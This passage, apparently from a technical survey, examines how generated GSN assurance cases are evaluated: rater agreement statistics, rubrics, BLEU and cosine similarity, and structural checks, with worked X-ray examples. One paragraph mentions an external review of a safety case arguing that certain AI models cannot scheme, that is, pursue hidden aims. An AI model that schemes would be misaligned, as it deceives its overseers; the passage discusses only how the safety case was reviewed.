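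The most detailed figures on human agreement concern defeaters, which are objections to an assurance argument. For Viger's team, GPT-4 wrote 75 objections to the cruise control case and 97 to the collider case. The team's reviewers scored three parts of each objection from 0 to 2 (best): what the flaw is, where it lies and why it matters. Rohlinger and colleagues later calculated kappa from the ratings of two reviewers.

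The "why" scores for the cruise control defeaters show how the calculation works:

| Score | Reviewer 1 | Reviewer 2 | Chance that both give it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.000 |
| 1 | 19 | 24 | 0.081 |
| 2 | 55 | 50 | 0.489 |
| Total | 75 | 75 | 0.570 |

Each figure in the last column is the product of the shares of defeaters to which the two reviewers gave that score. For the top score, it is 55/75 × 50/75, or 0.489. Adding the column gives a chance agreement of 0.57, which means that two people who assigned the same numbers of 0s, 1s and 2s at random would agree on about 43 of the 75 defeaters. The reviewers agreed on 42, or 0.56. Kappa is therefore (0.560 − 0.570) / (1 − 0.570), or about −0.02.

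Chance agreement is this high because both reviewers usually gave the top score of 2, one in 73% of cases and the other in 67%. Two people who usually give the same score will often match even when they interpret the text differently. If these reviewers had used the three scores equally often, chance agreement would have been only 0.33, and the same 42 matches would have produced a kappa of 0.34.

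The reviewers were about equally generous, but they did not agree on which explanations were weak. Reviewer 1 gave less than the top score to 20 defeaters and reviewer 2 to 25. With 42 matches in total, these two groups can have only six or seven defeaters in common, and random selection would give 6.7. Kappa has a known weakness: it can be low even when raters agree on most items, if nearly every item deserves the same score. These counts rule out the possibility that the reviewers agreed better than the kappa of −0.02 suggests.

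Rohlinger and colleagues found somewhat better agreement on the other parts:

| Kappa | Where | What | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control (75 defeaters) | 0.44 | 0.38 | −0.02 |
| Collider protection (97 defeaters) | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.15 |

By the usual conventions, the highest of these counts as moderate agreement and the others as fair, slight or none. For the collider "why" scores, the reviewers agreed on 61 of 97 defeaters (63%), compared with the 56.5% expected by chance. The same paper also reports much lower kappas, down to −0.50, but those cover a subset made up almost entirely of defeaters on which the reviewers had disagreed, so the low values result from how the subset was selected.

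In both cases, raters agree most on where a flaw lies and least on why it matters. A reviewer can settle the "where" score largely by checking whether the defeater names a particular claim, but the "why" score requires judging whether the reasoning holds up. This is a problem for using expert ratings, because the judgment a regulator has to make about a safety argument is much closer to the "why" score.

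These figures don't show that Odu's raters, with a tau of 0.69, agreed better than Viger's reviewers, because the two statistics measure agreement differently and the two groups judged different material. Odu's averages per rater are also not enough to calculate a kappa, which requires both raters' scores for each case.

### Noise or different views

Raters may disagree because of noise, such as a lapse of attention or a score they would change on another day, or because they hold different views and would defend their scores. Averaging over more people reduces the noise and brings the result closer to the right answer. But when raters hold different views, the average may describe nobody's opinion. For example, if half the panel considers a case totally reasonable and the other half considers it totally unreasonable, the average score is 3.

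The disagreement in Odu's ratings looks more like a difference in standards than noise, which would have pushed the scores in both directions. The first rater gave worse averages for six of the eight combinations of model and system, the same average for one, and a better average for one, by 0.2 points. Perhaps the stricter rater expected an added element to strengthen the argument and the other only expected it to fit, since the definition of reasonability permits both readings.

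The "why" scores are harder to explain. The scale probably contributed, because a 2 is reserved for reasons that are specific and reasonable, and generic ones get a 1. One defeater for the collider is that the argument relies entirely on a single monitoring system to detect lost beam particles, so the protection would fail if the monitor did. In the published analysis, its "why" gets a 1 because the assumed fault is so broad, but the defeater is also credited with finding a single point of failure that calls for evidence of reliability. A reviewer who cared more about consequences than about detail could fairly have given it a 2. Enough defeaters like this one could give two careful raters a kappa near zero.

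Knowing how sure each rater was would help in interpreting the ratings. A rater may give a 3 on a five-point scale because the argument is middling or because they know too little about infusion pumps to judge it. Cyra and Górski (2011), in *Support for Argument Structures Review and Assessment*, separate the decision from the confidence behind it. Their reviewers choose one of four decisions ("acceptable", "tolerable", "opposable" or "rejectable") and one of six levels of confidence, from "for sure" to "lack of confidence", which gives 24 possible answers.

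Behind the words is a calculation. Belief, written Bel, is the amount of support that a statement has already. Plausibility, written Pl, is the most that it could reach with new evidence. Confidence is then:

```
Conf = Bel + 1 − Pl
```

If a reviewer has no evidence either way, belief is 0, plausibility is 1 and confidence is 0. If the evidence leaves no uncertainty, belief equals plausibility and confidence is 1. A claim with a belief of 0.3 and a plausibility of 0.9 has a confidence of 0.4, which is "low confidence" on the scale.

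Cyra and Górski also have reviewers judge each fact, assumption and warrant, which is the statement of why the premises support the claim, instead of giving the whole argument a single score. Rules for each kind of reasoning then combine these judgements into an assessment of the top claim. In some arguments, one false premise defeats the conclusion, and in others it only weakens it, as when one of several medical examinations turns out to be unreliable. In the X-ray case, a reviewer would have to say whether ruling out faulty software and a faulty interlock is enough to rule out overradiation. Two reviewers who disagreed about the case could then see whether they differed over the test results or over that step. Neither Sivakumar and colleagues nor Odu's team used a scale of this kind. A single score can hide such differences, as Yu and colleagues observed with model judges, which gave similar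 overall ratings but disagreed on the separate criteria.

Reviewers can also assess an argument without scoring it. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes an external review of a human-written case that certain AI models cannot scheme, meaning pursue hidden aims of their own. The reviewers first checked the case against the rules of its notation, Claims-Arguments-Evidence, and found an incomplete top claim, poorly defined terms and unresolved defeaters. Two of them then went through every element of the argument, each taking a separate branch and criticising the other's work. They recorded the results as a list of defeaters attached to the argument.

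A list like this shows a case's authors what to fix, which a 3 out of 5 does not. It also turns a difference of opinion into a specific objection that someone can answer. But the two reviewers began with different branches, so nobody can calculate how often they would have found the same defeaters on their own. To measure that, both reviewers would have to assess at least some of the same branches before seeing each other's notes.

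### Clearer rubrics, more raters and blinding

A rubric that spells out what to look for may help raters agree. The best figures come from a study that used models as raters, so they only suggest what would happen with people. *DEER* (2025), a benchmark of AI systems that write expert reports, had five models grade the same reports and measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does but works with more than two raters. Alpha was 0.46 when the models judged overall quality and 0.55 when they had a detailed rubric along with guidance from experts in the subject. Splitting the rubric into many small items moved the models' scores away from those of human experts, and the scores recovered only after the guidance was added.

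A bad rubric can make ratings less accurate. In *RubricBench* (2026), two experienced annotators chose the better of two AI answers in 100 examples, using rubrics written by either people or a Gemini model. With the model's rubrics, their accuracy fell to 61%, compared with about 50% for guessing. The Gemini model's own accuracy fell from 83% with human rubrics to 54% with generated ones. Annotators who all follow the same poor rubric may well agree with each other more than before, so a rise in kappa does not prove that their judgement has improved.

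A useful rubric for assurance arguments would probably ask about individual steps. Five of the 19 practitioners in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* described a review in which someone checks at every step of the argument whether the lower claims support the upper one. They usually contrasted it with lighter reviews that check spelling or notation. Two raters can answer "Do G2 and G3 together establish G1, and if not, what is missing?" and compare their answers, but if they are asked "How reasonable is this case?", each has to decide what kind of review to do.

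Larger panels have a more predictable effect. If r is the typical correlation between two raters, a standard formula named after Spearman and Brown estimates R, the reliability of the average of k raters:

```
R = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)
```

In *DEER*, a single model's scores had a reliability of 0.48. From that, the formula predicts 0.82 for an average of five, which is the value the study reports.

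Human experts can agree only weakly when they rate AI output. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), 16 experts rated AI output on business decisions, and the average correlation between two experts' ratings was 0.158. If the Spearman-Brown formula applies here, the combined ratings of two such experts would have a reliability of 0.27, those of three would have 0.36, and those of all 16 would have 0.75. Safety engineers rating assurance arguments may agree more closely, but nobody has published ratings from a panel large enough to find out.

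The same study shows how much the agreement between two raters depends on which two are chosen. Although the average correlation was low, at least one of the 120 possible pairs of experts reached 0.88. If the researchers had recruited only those two, they would have reported excellent agreement. Odu's two raters were also colleagues on the same project, and may have learned to judge arguments the same way. Their tau of 0.69 might not hold for two engineers from different companies.

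The value of blinding is harder to quantify. *RubRIX* hid the names of the models and reported a kappa of 0.86 among its authors on a later sample, but it had no unblinded version for comparison. Judging whether a verdict on a short reply is appropriate is also easier than judging a safety case. None of the studies of generated assurance arguments discussed here tested whether raters score an argument differently when they know a machine wrote it.

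Such a test would take little effort. Researchers could redraw human and generated cases in the same style, shuffle them, and tell half the raters which were which. The main obstacle is the shortage of human-written cases. Raters who know the field have probably seen the X-ray case before and would recognise it even without its author's name.

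## Text similarity to a reference case

Rating generated cases by hand is slow, and two raters may disagree. A program can compare a generated case with a reference case in seconds and gives the same answer every time. Odu's team used exact match, BLEU and the cosine similarity of word vectors to make this comparison for cases that GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo produced from patterns. Sivakumar and colleagues also used cosine similarity, but calculated it from the output of BERT, an older language model from Google. All of these measures compare wording, though the BERT-based one can also match different words with related meanings.

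### Matching characters and phrases

A literal exact match would be 1 for identical texts and 0 for any others, which is of little use when a model writes its own sentences. What Odu's team called exact match is in practice a fuzzy comparison of characters. In a common version, a program counts the characters that the two texts share in the same order, M, and the total number of characters in both texts, T:

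```
ratio = 2 × M / T
```

In the X-ray case, the claim "Timer interlock operating correctly" has 35 characters, including spaces. If a model writes "Timer interlock not operating correctly", which has 39, all 35 original characters remain in order. The ratio is therefore 70/74, or 0.95, although the new claim contradicts the old one.

BLEU compares sequences of words. Papineni and colleagues at IBM introduced it in 2002 to evaluate machine translation. For each length n from one to four words, a program finds p_n, the share of the generated text's n-word sequences that also appear in the reference. It then takes the geometric mean of the four shares and multiplies it by a brevity penalty, BP, which lowers the score if the generated text has fewer words (c) than the reference (r):

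```
BLEU = BP × (p_1 × p_2 × p_3 × p_4)^(1/4)

BP = 1            if c > r
BP = e^(1 − r/c)  if c ≤ r
```

Four of the five words in the negated claim appear in the reference, so p_1 is 4/5. Two of its four pairs of adjacent words also appear, "Timer interlock" and "operating correctly", so p_2 is 2/4. None of its three-word sequences match, which makes p_3 and the whole score 0.

BLEU's score of 0 for the negated sentence doesn't show that it detected the negation, because it would also give 0 to "Timer interlock now operating correctly", which means almost the same as the original. The fuzzy ratio is also identical for the two sentences. Both scores reflect the insertion of a three-letter word, regardless of its meaning.

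BLEU can also compare a translation with several reference translations at once, but assurance researchers usually have only one reference case.

### Comparing texts as vectors

Cosine similarity treats each text as a vector, which is a list of numbers. In the simplest version, each position in the list stands for one word and the number there is how often the word occurs. For two such lists a and b, the similarity is:

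```
cos(a, b) = Σ a_i × b_i / (√(Σ a_i²) × √(Σ b_i²))
```

The numerator grows with every word the texts share, and the denominator corrects for their lengths. Word counts are never negative, so the result runs from 0, when the texts share no words, to 1, when they use the same words in the same proportions.

Cosine similarity based on shared words can score a contradiction higher than a faithful paraphrase. "Timer interlock operating correctly" has four different words and its negation has five. They share four, so the cosine is 4 / (√4 × √5), or about 0.89. A model could also have written "The device that ends each exposure on time works as designed", which is a faithful paraphrase but scores 0 because it shares no words with the original.

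BERT deals with the paraphrase much better. It splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into an embedding, a vector of several hundred numbers that also depends on the words around it. A program can then average the embeddings of a text's n tokens, h_1 to h_n, into one vector and use the same cosine formula as before:

```
v = (h_1 + h_2 + … + h_n) / n
similarity = cos(v_reference, v_generated)
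```

Embeddings improve on word counts because words with related meanings tend to get similar embeddings, so "works as designed" can score well against "operating correctly" though the two share no words. BERT is much less reliable on negation. In *What BERT Is Not*, Ettinger (2020) had it complete sentences such as "A robin is a" and "A robin is not a", and it favoured "bird" for both. She tested BERT's predictions, not its cosine similarities, so her results don't show how much a "not" would lower a similarity score, but they give little reason to expect a large drop.

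The standard BERT model also accepts at most 512 tokens at a time. The X-ray case fits easily, but a program would have to split the 509-element collider case and find a way to combine the results.

### Damage that barely affects the score

Researchers usually compare whole cases, where a single word affects the similarity score even less than it does in one claim. The nine elements of the X-ray case contain 35 words, excluding labels such as G1. The table gives the word-count cosine between the original case and four damaged copies.

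| Change to the X-ray case | Cosine with the original |
|---|---|
| Swap "Formal verification results" with "Fault tree analysis" | 1.00 |
| Add "not" to the claim about the timer interlock | 0.99 |
| Add "not" to all three claims | 0.94 |
| Delete the timer interlock claim and both its items of evidence | 0.93 |

In the swapped copy, a proof about a program supports the claim about the timer interlock, and a fault tree analysis supports the claim about the software. The copy contains the same words, so the cosine similarity is exactly 1. Redirecting every support link in the case, including the links to the top claim, would not change a word-count score. BLEU depends on word order, but moving a line changes only the word sequences that cross its edges. BLEU is still 0.90 when the swapped copy is scored as one continuous text.

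The third copy's claims are that the software isn't operating as intended, the interlock isn't operating correctly, and the causes of overradiation have not been eliminated. These claims should alarm any reader, but the third copy scores higher than the fourth, which is only incomplete.

In *Evaluating Metrics for Safety with LLM-as-Judges*, Clegg, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) worry mainly about incompleteness. They object that the measures Odu's team used do not capture meaning as people understand it, or measure what a model should have included but left out. The second objection is a little too strong, since deleting the timer branch lowers the cosine and would also trigger BLEU's brevity penalty. But the drop depends on how many words are missing, not on how much they matter. Deleting the branch removes half of the argument about overradiation but lowers the cosine by only 0.07.

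Clegg and colleagues give a medical example of how a small difference in text can matter a great deal. A patient who has received bleomycin, a chemotherapy drug, may suffer severe lung damage, even years later, from the high oxygen levels routinely used under general anaesthetic. A risk assessment that omitted the word "bleomycin" could still be almost identical in wording to a good one.

Clegg and colleagues' trial framework for such assessments handles omissions differently. It compares one AI-written risk assessment with another from a specialist agent and checks a list of critical items. If a major item is missing, the score for critical items can't exceed 0.40 and the overall score can't exceed 69 out of 100, however well the rest matches. An assurance case could have a similar list, perhaps with one item for each serious hazard. Clegg and colleagues don't report how often their framework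 catches errors, and they point out that nobody would detect a risk that both assessments missed. Comparison with a reference case has the same gap. For example, the X-ray reference has no list of causes, so a generated case isn't marked down for omitting one.

### GPT-4's cosines and the experts' scores

The clearest evidence of how these measures work in practice comes from the 2023 experiments with GPT-4, because Sivakumar and colleagues calculated BERT cosine similarities for the same 32 cases that their raters compared with the references. Higher similarities and lower ratings are better.

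| Prompt | Tire noise, cosine | Tire noise, raters | X-ray, cosine | X-ray, raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither background nor GSN rules | 0.900 | 3.5 | 0.867 | 3.5 |
| Background only | 0.880 | 2.8 | 0.902 | 3.0 |
| GSN rules only | 0.897 | 3.25 | 0.817 | 3.5 |
| Both | 0.895 | 2.5 | 0.895 | 3.5 |
| Average | 0.89 | 3.0 | 0.87 | 3.38 |

The cosine similarities look excellent, but the ratings are less impressive, since a 3 on the raters' scale means only "moderately correct". For the tire-noise cases, the two measures also rank the prompts in nearly opposite orders, with the same order for only one of the six possible pairs. The prompt with neither background nor GSN rules got the highest cosine, 0.90, and the raters' worst score, 3.5.

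The four tire-noise cosines lie within 0.02 of each other, so their order could easily change in another set of runs. They don't prove that a higher BERT cosine goes with a lower rating. The safer conclusion is that the cosine hardly changed while the ratings of the best and worst prompts differed by a full point. In the X-ray results, the prompt with the highest cosine also has the best rating, but the other three prompts all received a 3.5, with cosines from 0.817 to 0.895.

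Sivakumar and colleagues suggest that the ratings are lower because the cosine captures meaning without directly assessing structure. That is probably part of the explanation, and another part may be that BERT cosines are high to begin with. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, found that embeddings from BERT and two similar models point in a narrow range of directions, so even unrelated words can have a cosine well above 0. Two short safety cases in structured prose also share a layout, labels such as G1 and Sn1, and a vocabulary of claims and evidence.

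The paper's description of the scale hides this problem. It describes −1 as no similarity and 1 as similarity, which makes 0.89 look very near the top of a long scale. But −1 means that two vectors point in opposite directions, and texts of this kind are unlikely to score near that. If two unrelated safety cases typically score 0.80, the useful part of the scale runs only from 0.80 to 1.

Researchers could test whether a high similarity score shows that GPT-4 wrote about the right system by comparing the 16 generated X-ray cases with the tire-noise reference, and the 16 tire-noise cases with the X-ray reference. This would require no new generated cases or additional raters. A score of 0.89 would be good evidence that GPT-4 had written about the right system if these mismatched pairs averaged 0.60, but very weak evidence if they averaged 0.85.

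A cosine of 0.89 also doesn't mean that 89% of the claims are right. Cosine similarity doesn't measure structure either, as Sivakumar and colleagues acknowledge in their paper. Yet in their discussion, they estimate that GPT-4's safety cases may be, at best, about 80 to 90% structurally and semantically correct. They don't explain where the estimate comes from, but it is close to the range of their cosines, 0.817 to 0.902.

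### How much of the score comes from the pattern

Odu's team found a far wider spread of cosines in 2024. Cosines ranged from 0.04 to 0.23 when the models had no supporting knowledge and rose to as much as 0.92 when they had it. Some of this increase may reflect a better ability to write assurance cases, but the supporting knowledge included text that the models could copy.

For ACAS Xu, the collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, the generated cases scored between 0.85 and 0.90 even when the prompt contained no domain information. A model can hardly argue well about an aircraft system without information about it, so these scores probably don't reflect the quality of the arguments. The model may have remembered the published case, but a simpler explanation is that the prompt included the same pattern used to write the reference case. Much of the reference's wording was therefore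 already in the prompt, and a model could reproduce it by leaving the pattern's fixed parts unchanged.

The X-ray case can serve to show how large this effect might be. To turn it back into a pattern, replace everything specific to the machine with blanks:

```
G1: All causes of {hazard} have been eliminated
    C1: Identified all causes of {hazard}
    S1: Argument over all identified causes
        G2: {component 1} operating as intended
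            Sn1: Formal verification results
            Sn2: Testing results
        G3: {component 2} operating correctly
            Sn3: Fault tree analysis
            Sn4: Testing results
```

This pattern contains 30 of the original 35 words. Even before a model fills the blanks, the pattern's word-count cosine with the finished X-ray case is 0.94, if the blanks themselves are not counted. Now suppose a model fills them for the wrong system, with "fire" as the hazard and "sprinkler" and "smoke detector" as the components. The resulting fire safety case has nothing to do with radiation, but it still scores 0.89.

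Researchers who generate cases from patterns should therefore score the unfilled pattern against the reference and publish the result as a baseline. With s as the score of the generated case and b as the score of the pattern, they could then report the gain:

```
gain = (s − b) / (1 − b)
```

The gain has the same form as Cohen's kappa, with the blank pattern in place of chance agreement. A gain of 1 means that the model matched everything the pattern left open, and a gain of 0 means that its output was no closer to the reference than the blank pattern. For example, if the ACAS Xu pattern scored 0.85 by itself, a generated case with a cosine of 0.90 would have a gain of a third. The fire safety case has a gain of −0.94 because its wrong words make it less similar to the reference than the blank pattern is.

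The baseline would also make comparisons between systems fairer. Some patterns fix nearly every sentence while others leave most of the text open, so equal cosine scores on two systems can reflect very different contributions from the model.

Clegg and colleagues report that Graydon and Lehman doubt that asking a model the same thing five times and averaging the scores, as Odu's team did, is a realistic way to evaluate its output. An engineer needs one draft, and the average can be high even if one of the five is bad.

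### Some agreement with experts

Despite these faults, similarity may tell us something about quality. A draft that shares no content with a competent engineer's case is more likely to be off topic than one that shares a lot. When the reference and generated cases are meant to follow the same pattern, a low score can also show that the model ignored the pattern or left out half of it.

Odu's data allow a rough check of whether cosine similarity agrees with raters' judgments. The eight combinations of model and system can be ranked by cosine similarity and by the average of the two raters' reasonability scores. Spearman's correlation between the two rankings is about 0.65, where 1 means they are identical and around 0 means they are unrelated. Combinations with higher cosine similarity tended to get better ratings.

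Eight points are weak evidence. Two unrelated rankings of eight items would produce a correlation at least this strong, in either direction, about one time in eleven. The points also aren't independent, because they come from only four systems and both models worked from the same pattern and reference for each system. The evidence is therefore closer to four observations than to eight.

The correlation could also come from the patterns. When a pattern supplies more of the finished argument, the generated case will resemble the reference more closely, and raters will probably find it more reasonable because people wrote more of it. This seems true of ACAS Xu, which had the best reasonability scores of the four systems. If the patterns explain the correlation, cosine similarity would predict ratings across systems but would not help an engineer, who has to choose between drafts for the same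 system.

A better test would keep the system and the model fixed. Each combination has five attempts, so researchers could check whether the attempts with higher cosine similarity also got better ratings. A correlation within most of the eight combinations would be much stronger evidence than the correlation of 0.65.

Evidence from medicine is less encouraging. Clegg and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Fukui and colleagues on answering questions from a Japanese hospital's nuclear medicine manual. Measures that compare strings of text did not correlate with radiologists' judgments of the answers. A measure that uses a language model ranked the systems more like the experts did, but its scores correlated only modestly with theirs. Short answers from a manual leave less room for legitimate variation than safety arguments do, so they should be an easier case for text similarity.

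### Why cosines from different studies don't compare

Sivakumar's team reported an average of 0.87 for the X-ray cases with GPT-4, and Odu's team reported up to 0.92 with GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo. These scores don't show that Odu's models came closer to their references, because one team used BERT embeddings and the other used word vectors. As the timer paraphrase shows, that choice can change a score from 0 to something quite high.

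In *Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs* (2026), Ikhwantri and Marijan recalculated the cosine similarities for the generated cases from both earlier studies. The average was 0.042 for Sivakumar's cases, about a twentieth of the original figure, and 0.105 for Odu's. The generated texts hadn't changed, so the difference must come from how the researchers prepared and compared them.

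One possible cause of such a difference is the choice of which texts to compare. A program can join all the elements of each case into a single text, or it can compare elements one by one and average the results. A perfect copy of the X-ray case, compared as a single text, has a word-count cosine of 1 with the original. If a program instead compares each of the copy's nine elements with each of the original's nine and averages all 81 cosines, the copy scores 0.20, because most of the pairs contain unrelated elements, such as "Fault tree analysis" and "Software operating as intended".

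Smaller choices also affect the score, such as whether a program keeps labels like G1, drops common words like "of" and "all", or gives rare words extra weight. Each choice can be reasonable, but readers need a record of them to interpret a cosine. To compare an old model fairly with a new one, researchers need to run the same program on both sets of cases with the same references. Publishing the scores of an unrelated case and a blank pattern as well would give readers at least two scores to compare against.

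### Checking support instead of resemblance

Some newer work checks whether each piece of evidence supports its claim, which is closer to what reviewers ask than whether the text resembles a reference case. *An Agentic RAG and Evaluation Framework for Assurance Case Generation* uses natural language inference, a task in which a program decides whether one text, the premise, supports another, the hypothesis. For every link in an assurance case, the supporting element is the premise and the claim above it is the hypothesis. This method doesn't use a reference case, so a generated argument doesn't lose marks for differing from one.

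Ikhwantri and colleagues tested this in August 2026 on a wildfire monitoring system that must comply with the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. They had too few real examples to train a classifier, so they used a language model to generate 40 assurance cases from the product's technical documents and extracted about 2,700 pairs of elements. After training on these, a version of BERT reached an accuracy of 0.88 on pairs drawn from an independent auditor's records, covering three legal requirements that were not in the training data. The same model trained only on the few real examples reached 0.54.

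The test set contained only 24 pairs, so an accuracy of 0.88 means 21 correct answers, with a standard confidence interval of about 69% to 96%. Ikhwantri and colleagues also tried training on pairs that a model had written without access to the technical documents. This lowered accuracy from 0.83 to 0.70 on a 30-pair variant of the test, or four fewer correct answers.

The product's owner, who was also a co-author, reviewed a sample of predictions from the classifier version that had scored 0.88 for accuracy. The owner could answer "yes", "no" or "unsure" to whether each prediction was technically correct, and answered "yes" for only 42% of them.

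It is also unclear how much the classifier relies on text similarity. To create examples of evidence that does not support a claim, Ikhwantri and colleagues paired elements that had no direct link, such as an item of evidence and an unrelated claim at the same level of the case. Such elements will often be about different subjects, so a classifier could reject many of the pairs because they share few words. A harder test would pair evidence with a claim on the same subject that it does not support. For example, it could pair a successful test of the timer interlock with the claim "Timer interlock not operating correctly", or with a claim about a later, untested version of the interlock.

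## Checking the structure of the argument

A word-count score stays the same if someone redirects every arrow in the X-ray case. To detect such a change, a program has to check how the elements connect. It can test the diagram against the rules of GSN without a reference case, or compare the arrows with those in a human-written case.

### Rules that a program can check

SCSC states most of the rules of GSN precisely enough to turn into code. Every element needs a unique identifier. Each kind of arrow may join only certain types of element. For example, only goals (GSN's term for claims) may support a strategy, so an author who wants to support a strategy with a test report has to add a goal between them that states what the report establishes. Two goals may share an item of evidence, but no goal may support itself, even through a chain of other elements. A hollow diamond marks a goal or strategy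 that the author has left undeveloped.

*Checks*, a documentation page for a GSN tool, lists 28 automatic checks. They cover the rules above and add some practical ones: the top element must be a goal, every arrow must point to something that exists, and every element must be reachable from the top. A goal with nothing beneath it produces an error unless the author has marked it as undeveloped. Such software is older than large language models. Yu and colleagues, who later had models check the syntax, mention a tool called AdvoCATE that supported automated review in 2012.

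The X-ray case passes these checks:

| Check | X-ray case |
|---|---|
| Unique identifiers | Nine elements, nine identifiers |
| One top element, which is a goal | G1 |
| Allowed links | One goal to context, one goal to strategy, two strategy to goal, four goal to solution |
| No circular support | Every arrow leads one level down |
| No unsupported goal or strategy | G1, S1, G2 and G3 all have something beneath them |
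| Everything reachable from the top | Yes |

The check for unique identifiers ignores the text, so Sn2 and Sn4 pass even though both read "Testing results" and could refer to the same report.

SCSC also has grammar rules, which none of the 28 checks cover. A goal must be a full sentence and a solution must be a noun phrase. A context is a full sentence if it explains something and a noun phrase if it refers to a document. G2 and G3 break the rule for goals because "Software operating as intended" is not a full sentence, but that is easy to fix.

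C1, "Identified all causes of overradiation", is the weakest part of the argument in this example, and a grammar check would happen to flag it because it is neither a sentence nor a noun phrase. To correct it, the author would have to choose what it means. "List of identified causes of overradiation" would refer to a document, which the author would then have to supply. "The engineers have identified all causes of overradiation" would be a claim, and a reader would want to know what supports it.

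### What the checks catch in generated cases

In 2024 Odu's team asked GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo for assurance cases without giving them a pattern, an example or a description of GSN. Most of the results had no clear hierarchy. GPT-4 Turbo used two element types that GSN doesn't have, "Inference" in an infusion pump case and "Argument" in a case for the underwater robot BlueROV2. In a collision avoidance case, it used the letter S for both strategies and solutions. GPT-4o left some elements of a robot case unlabeled, and in a retinal scanner case it abbreviated "solution" in six ways, including "su", "sp" and "sd". Software could easily detect the invented types and missing labels. The odd abbreviations are confusing, but GSN allows them because it requires labels to be unique and doesn't prescribe how to form them.

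Other errors appeared when the prompt included a pattern. Both models occasionally repeated a goal, sometimes with the same label and text. They also left pattern decorators in finished cases, such as the mark showing that an element still has blanks to fill, so a reader couldn't tell whether the element was complete. Odu's team give examples of these errors but no error rates, so it's hard to tell whether newer models make fewer of them. People make some of the same mistakes, as the duplicate labels in the reference cases show.

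Newer systems can prevent many formal errors by restricting the output. In *An Agentic RAG and Evaluation Framework for Assurance Case Generation* (August 2026), a Qwen model fills in a fixed template of claims, arguments and evidence, and software then repairs malformed output. If a case from such a system has no invented element types, the template may be the reason. The same study measures how many items of evidence cite a document. Across 70 generated cases, 307 of 356 items (86%) did, citing 42 different sources. Ikhwantri and colleagues describe this as a measure of traceability, not correctness. A missing citation is a useful warning, but a cited document may not support the claim.

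### How many branches are correct?

Odu's team also found large differences in size. They gave both models the same pattern for BlueROV2, and the two cases that they illustrate have 42 elements (GPT-4o) and 18 (GPT-4 Turbo), compared with 24 in the reference. The pattern leaves open how many copies of three elements to make:

| Case | Copies of goal G3 | Copies of assumption A1 | Copies of goal G10 | Total elements |
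|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 3 | 3 | 1 | 24 |
| GPT-4o | 3 | 3 | 3 | 42 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 1 | 1 | 1 | 18 |

The pattern requires at least one copy of each goal and allows any number of copies of the assumption, so all three cases conform to it. Only someone who knows the robot can judge how many copies it needs. GPT-4o's case is also larger because it developed two copies of G3 that the human authors left undeveloped, which may well be an improvement. The reference may be in disconnected pieces, since Odu counts 21 links and connecting its 24 elements would take at least 23.

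A program could also check whether a case follows its pattern. Odu, Méndez Beltrán and colleagues (2024), in *SmartGSN*, built an online tool that does this by text similarity. It uses GPT-4o or GPT-4 Turbo to report a pattern as present if the BLEU score or cosine similarity reaches a threshold. They tested it on five human-written cases, all based on known patterns. At a threshold of 0.4, it found a pattern in every case, though only one of the two in the BlueROV2 case. At 0.6 it missed the patterns in the infusion pump and retinal scanner cases, and at 0.8 it found none. Comparing the arrows would probably work better, because they stay the same when a pattern's blanks are filled with long technical descriptions that change much of the wording.

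### The GSN quiz

Researchers have also tested models on the rules for structuring an argument. In 2023, Sivakumar and colleagues gave GPT-4 a 19-question quiz. One question asked whether a parent element can have several children, and another asked for a sample goal connected to two sub-goals. GPT-4 averaged 1.44, where 1 is the best possible score.

GPT-4 got much worse ratings when it wrote whole safety cases, but those ratings measure something different, so the gap is hard to interpret. The prompts provide a better test of whether its main problem was ignorance of the notation, because half of them included the rules of GSN. For the tire-noise case, adding the rules improved the similarity rating by about 0.3 points. For the X-ray case, adding them made no difference when the prompt lacked background information, and worsened the rating from 3.0 to 3.5 when the prompt included it. The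 rules should have helped more if ignorance of the notation had been the main problem.

Odu's team got a similar result with GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo. The top text similarity scores came most often from a prompt that left out the general description of GSN but included formal rules based on GSN, so the description may have been redundant. The team had expected the prompt with the most information to score best.

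The quiz questions don't concern a real system, so a good score doesn't show that a model can argue. When asked for a goal with two sub-goals, a model can write almost any three claims and connect them correctly. The author of an assurance case has to work out whether the two sub-goals are true of the actual system and are enough to establish the goal. A good score also doesn't guarantee that a model will follow the rules when it writes. GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of the model that Sivakumar and colleagues graded A, still invented the "Inference" element.

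### Comparing the links with a reference case

Ikhwantri and Marijan compare both elements and links in *Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis* (2026). Their method first pairs each element of the reference with at most one element of the generated case, choosing the pairs that give the highest total similarity in meaning. It then compares the links between paired elements:

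```
node recall    = paired elements / all elements in the reference
edge precision = shared links / links in the generated case
edge recall    = shared links / links in the reference
edge F1        = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
```

The last three lines count only links with a paired element at both ends. F1 combines precision and recall, and is high only if both are high.

As an example, take six elements of the X-ray case as the reference:

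```
G1: All causes of overradiation have been eliminated
    S1: Argument over all identified causes
        G2: Software operating as intended
            Sn1: Formal verification results
        G3: Timer interlock operating correctly
            Sn3: Fault tree analysis
```

Suppose a model generates this case:

```
A: The machine cannot give an excessive dose
    B: The software meets its specification
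        D: Proof of the program
        E: Fault tree for the timer
    C: The timer ends each exposure on time
        F: Operator training records
```

Five pairs are obvious: G1 with A, G2 with B, G3 with C, Sn1 with D and Sn3 with E. The remaining two nodes, S1 and F, are unrelated, but the published definition has no minimum similarity, so the method pairs them anyway and node recall is 6/6, or 1. Each case has five links, and the only one they share is from the software claim to the proof. Link precision and recall are therefore both 1/5, and F1 is 0.20.

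If the minimum similarity were high enough to exclude the pair of S1 and F, node recall would be 5/6, or 0.83. Two of the reference's links and four of the generated case's links would then count, again with one in common. Link precision would be 1/4, recall 1/2 and F1 0.33.

Two of the four generated links that don't match the reference are real mistakes. One uses a fault tree for the timer to support the software claim, and the other uses training records to support the timer claim. The other two links, from A to B and from A to C, are acceptable. They count as errors only because the reference has a strategy between the top goal and its sub-goals. A strategy only describes the reasoning, so the assertion is the same without it. Edge F1 therefore penalizes a harmless difference as much as misplaced evidence.

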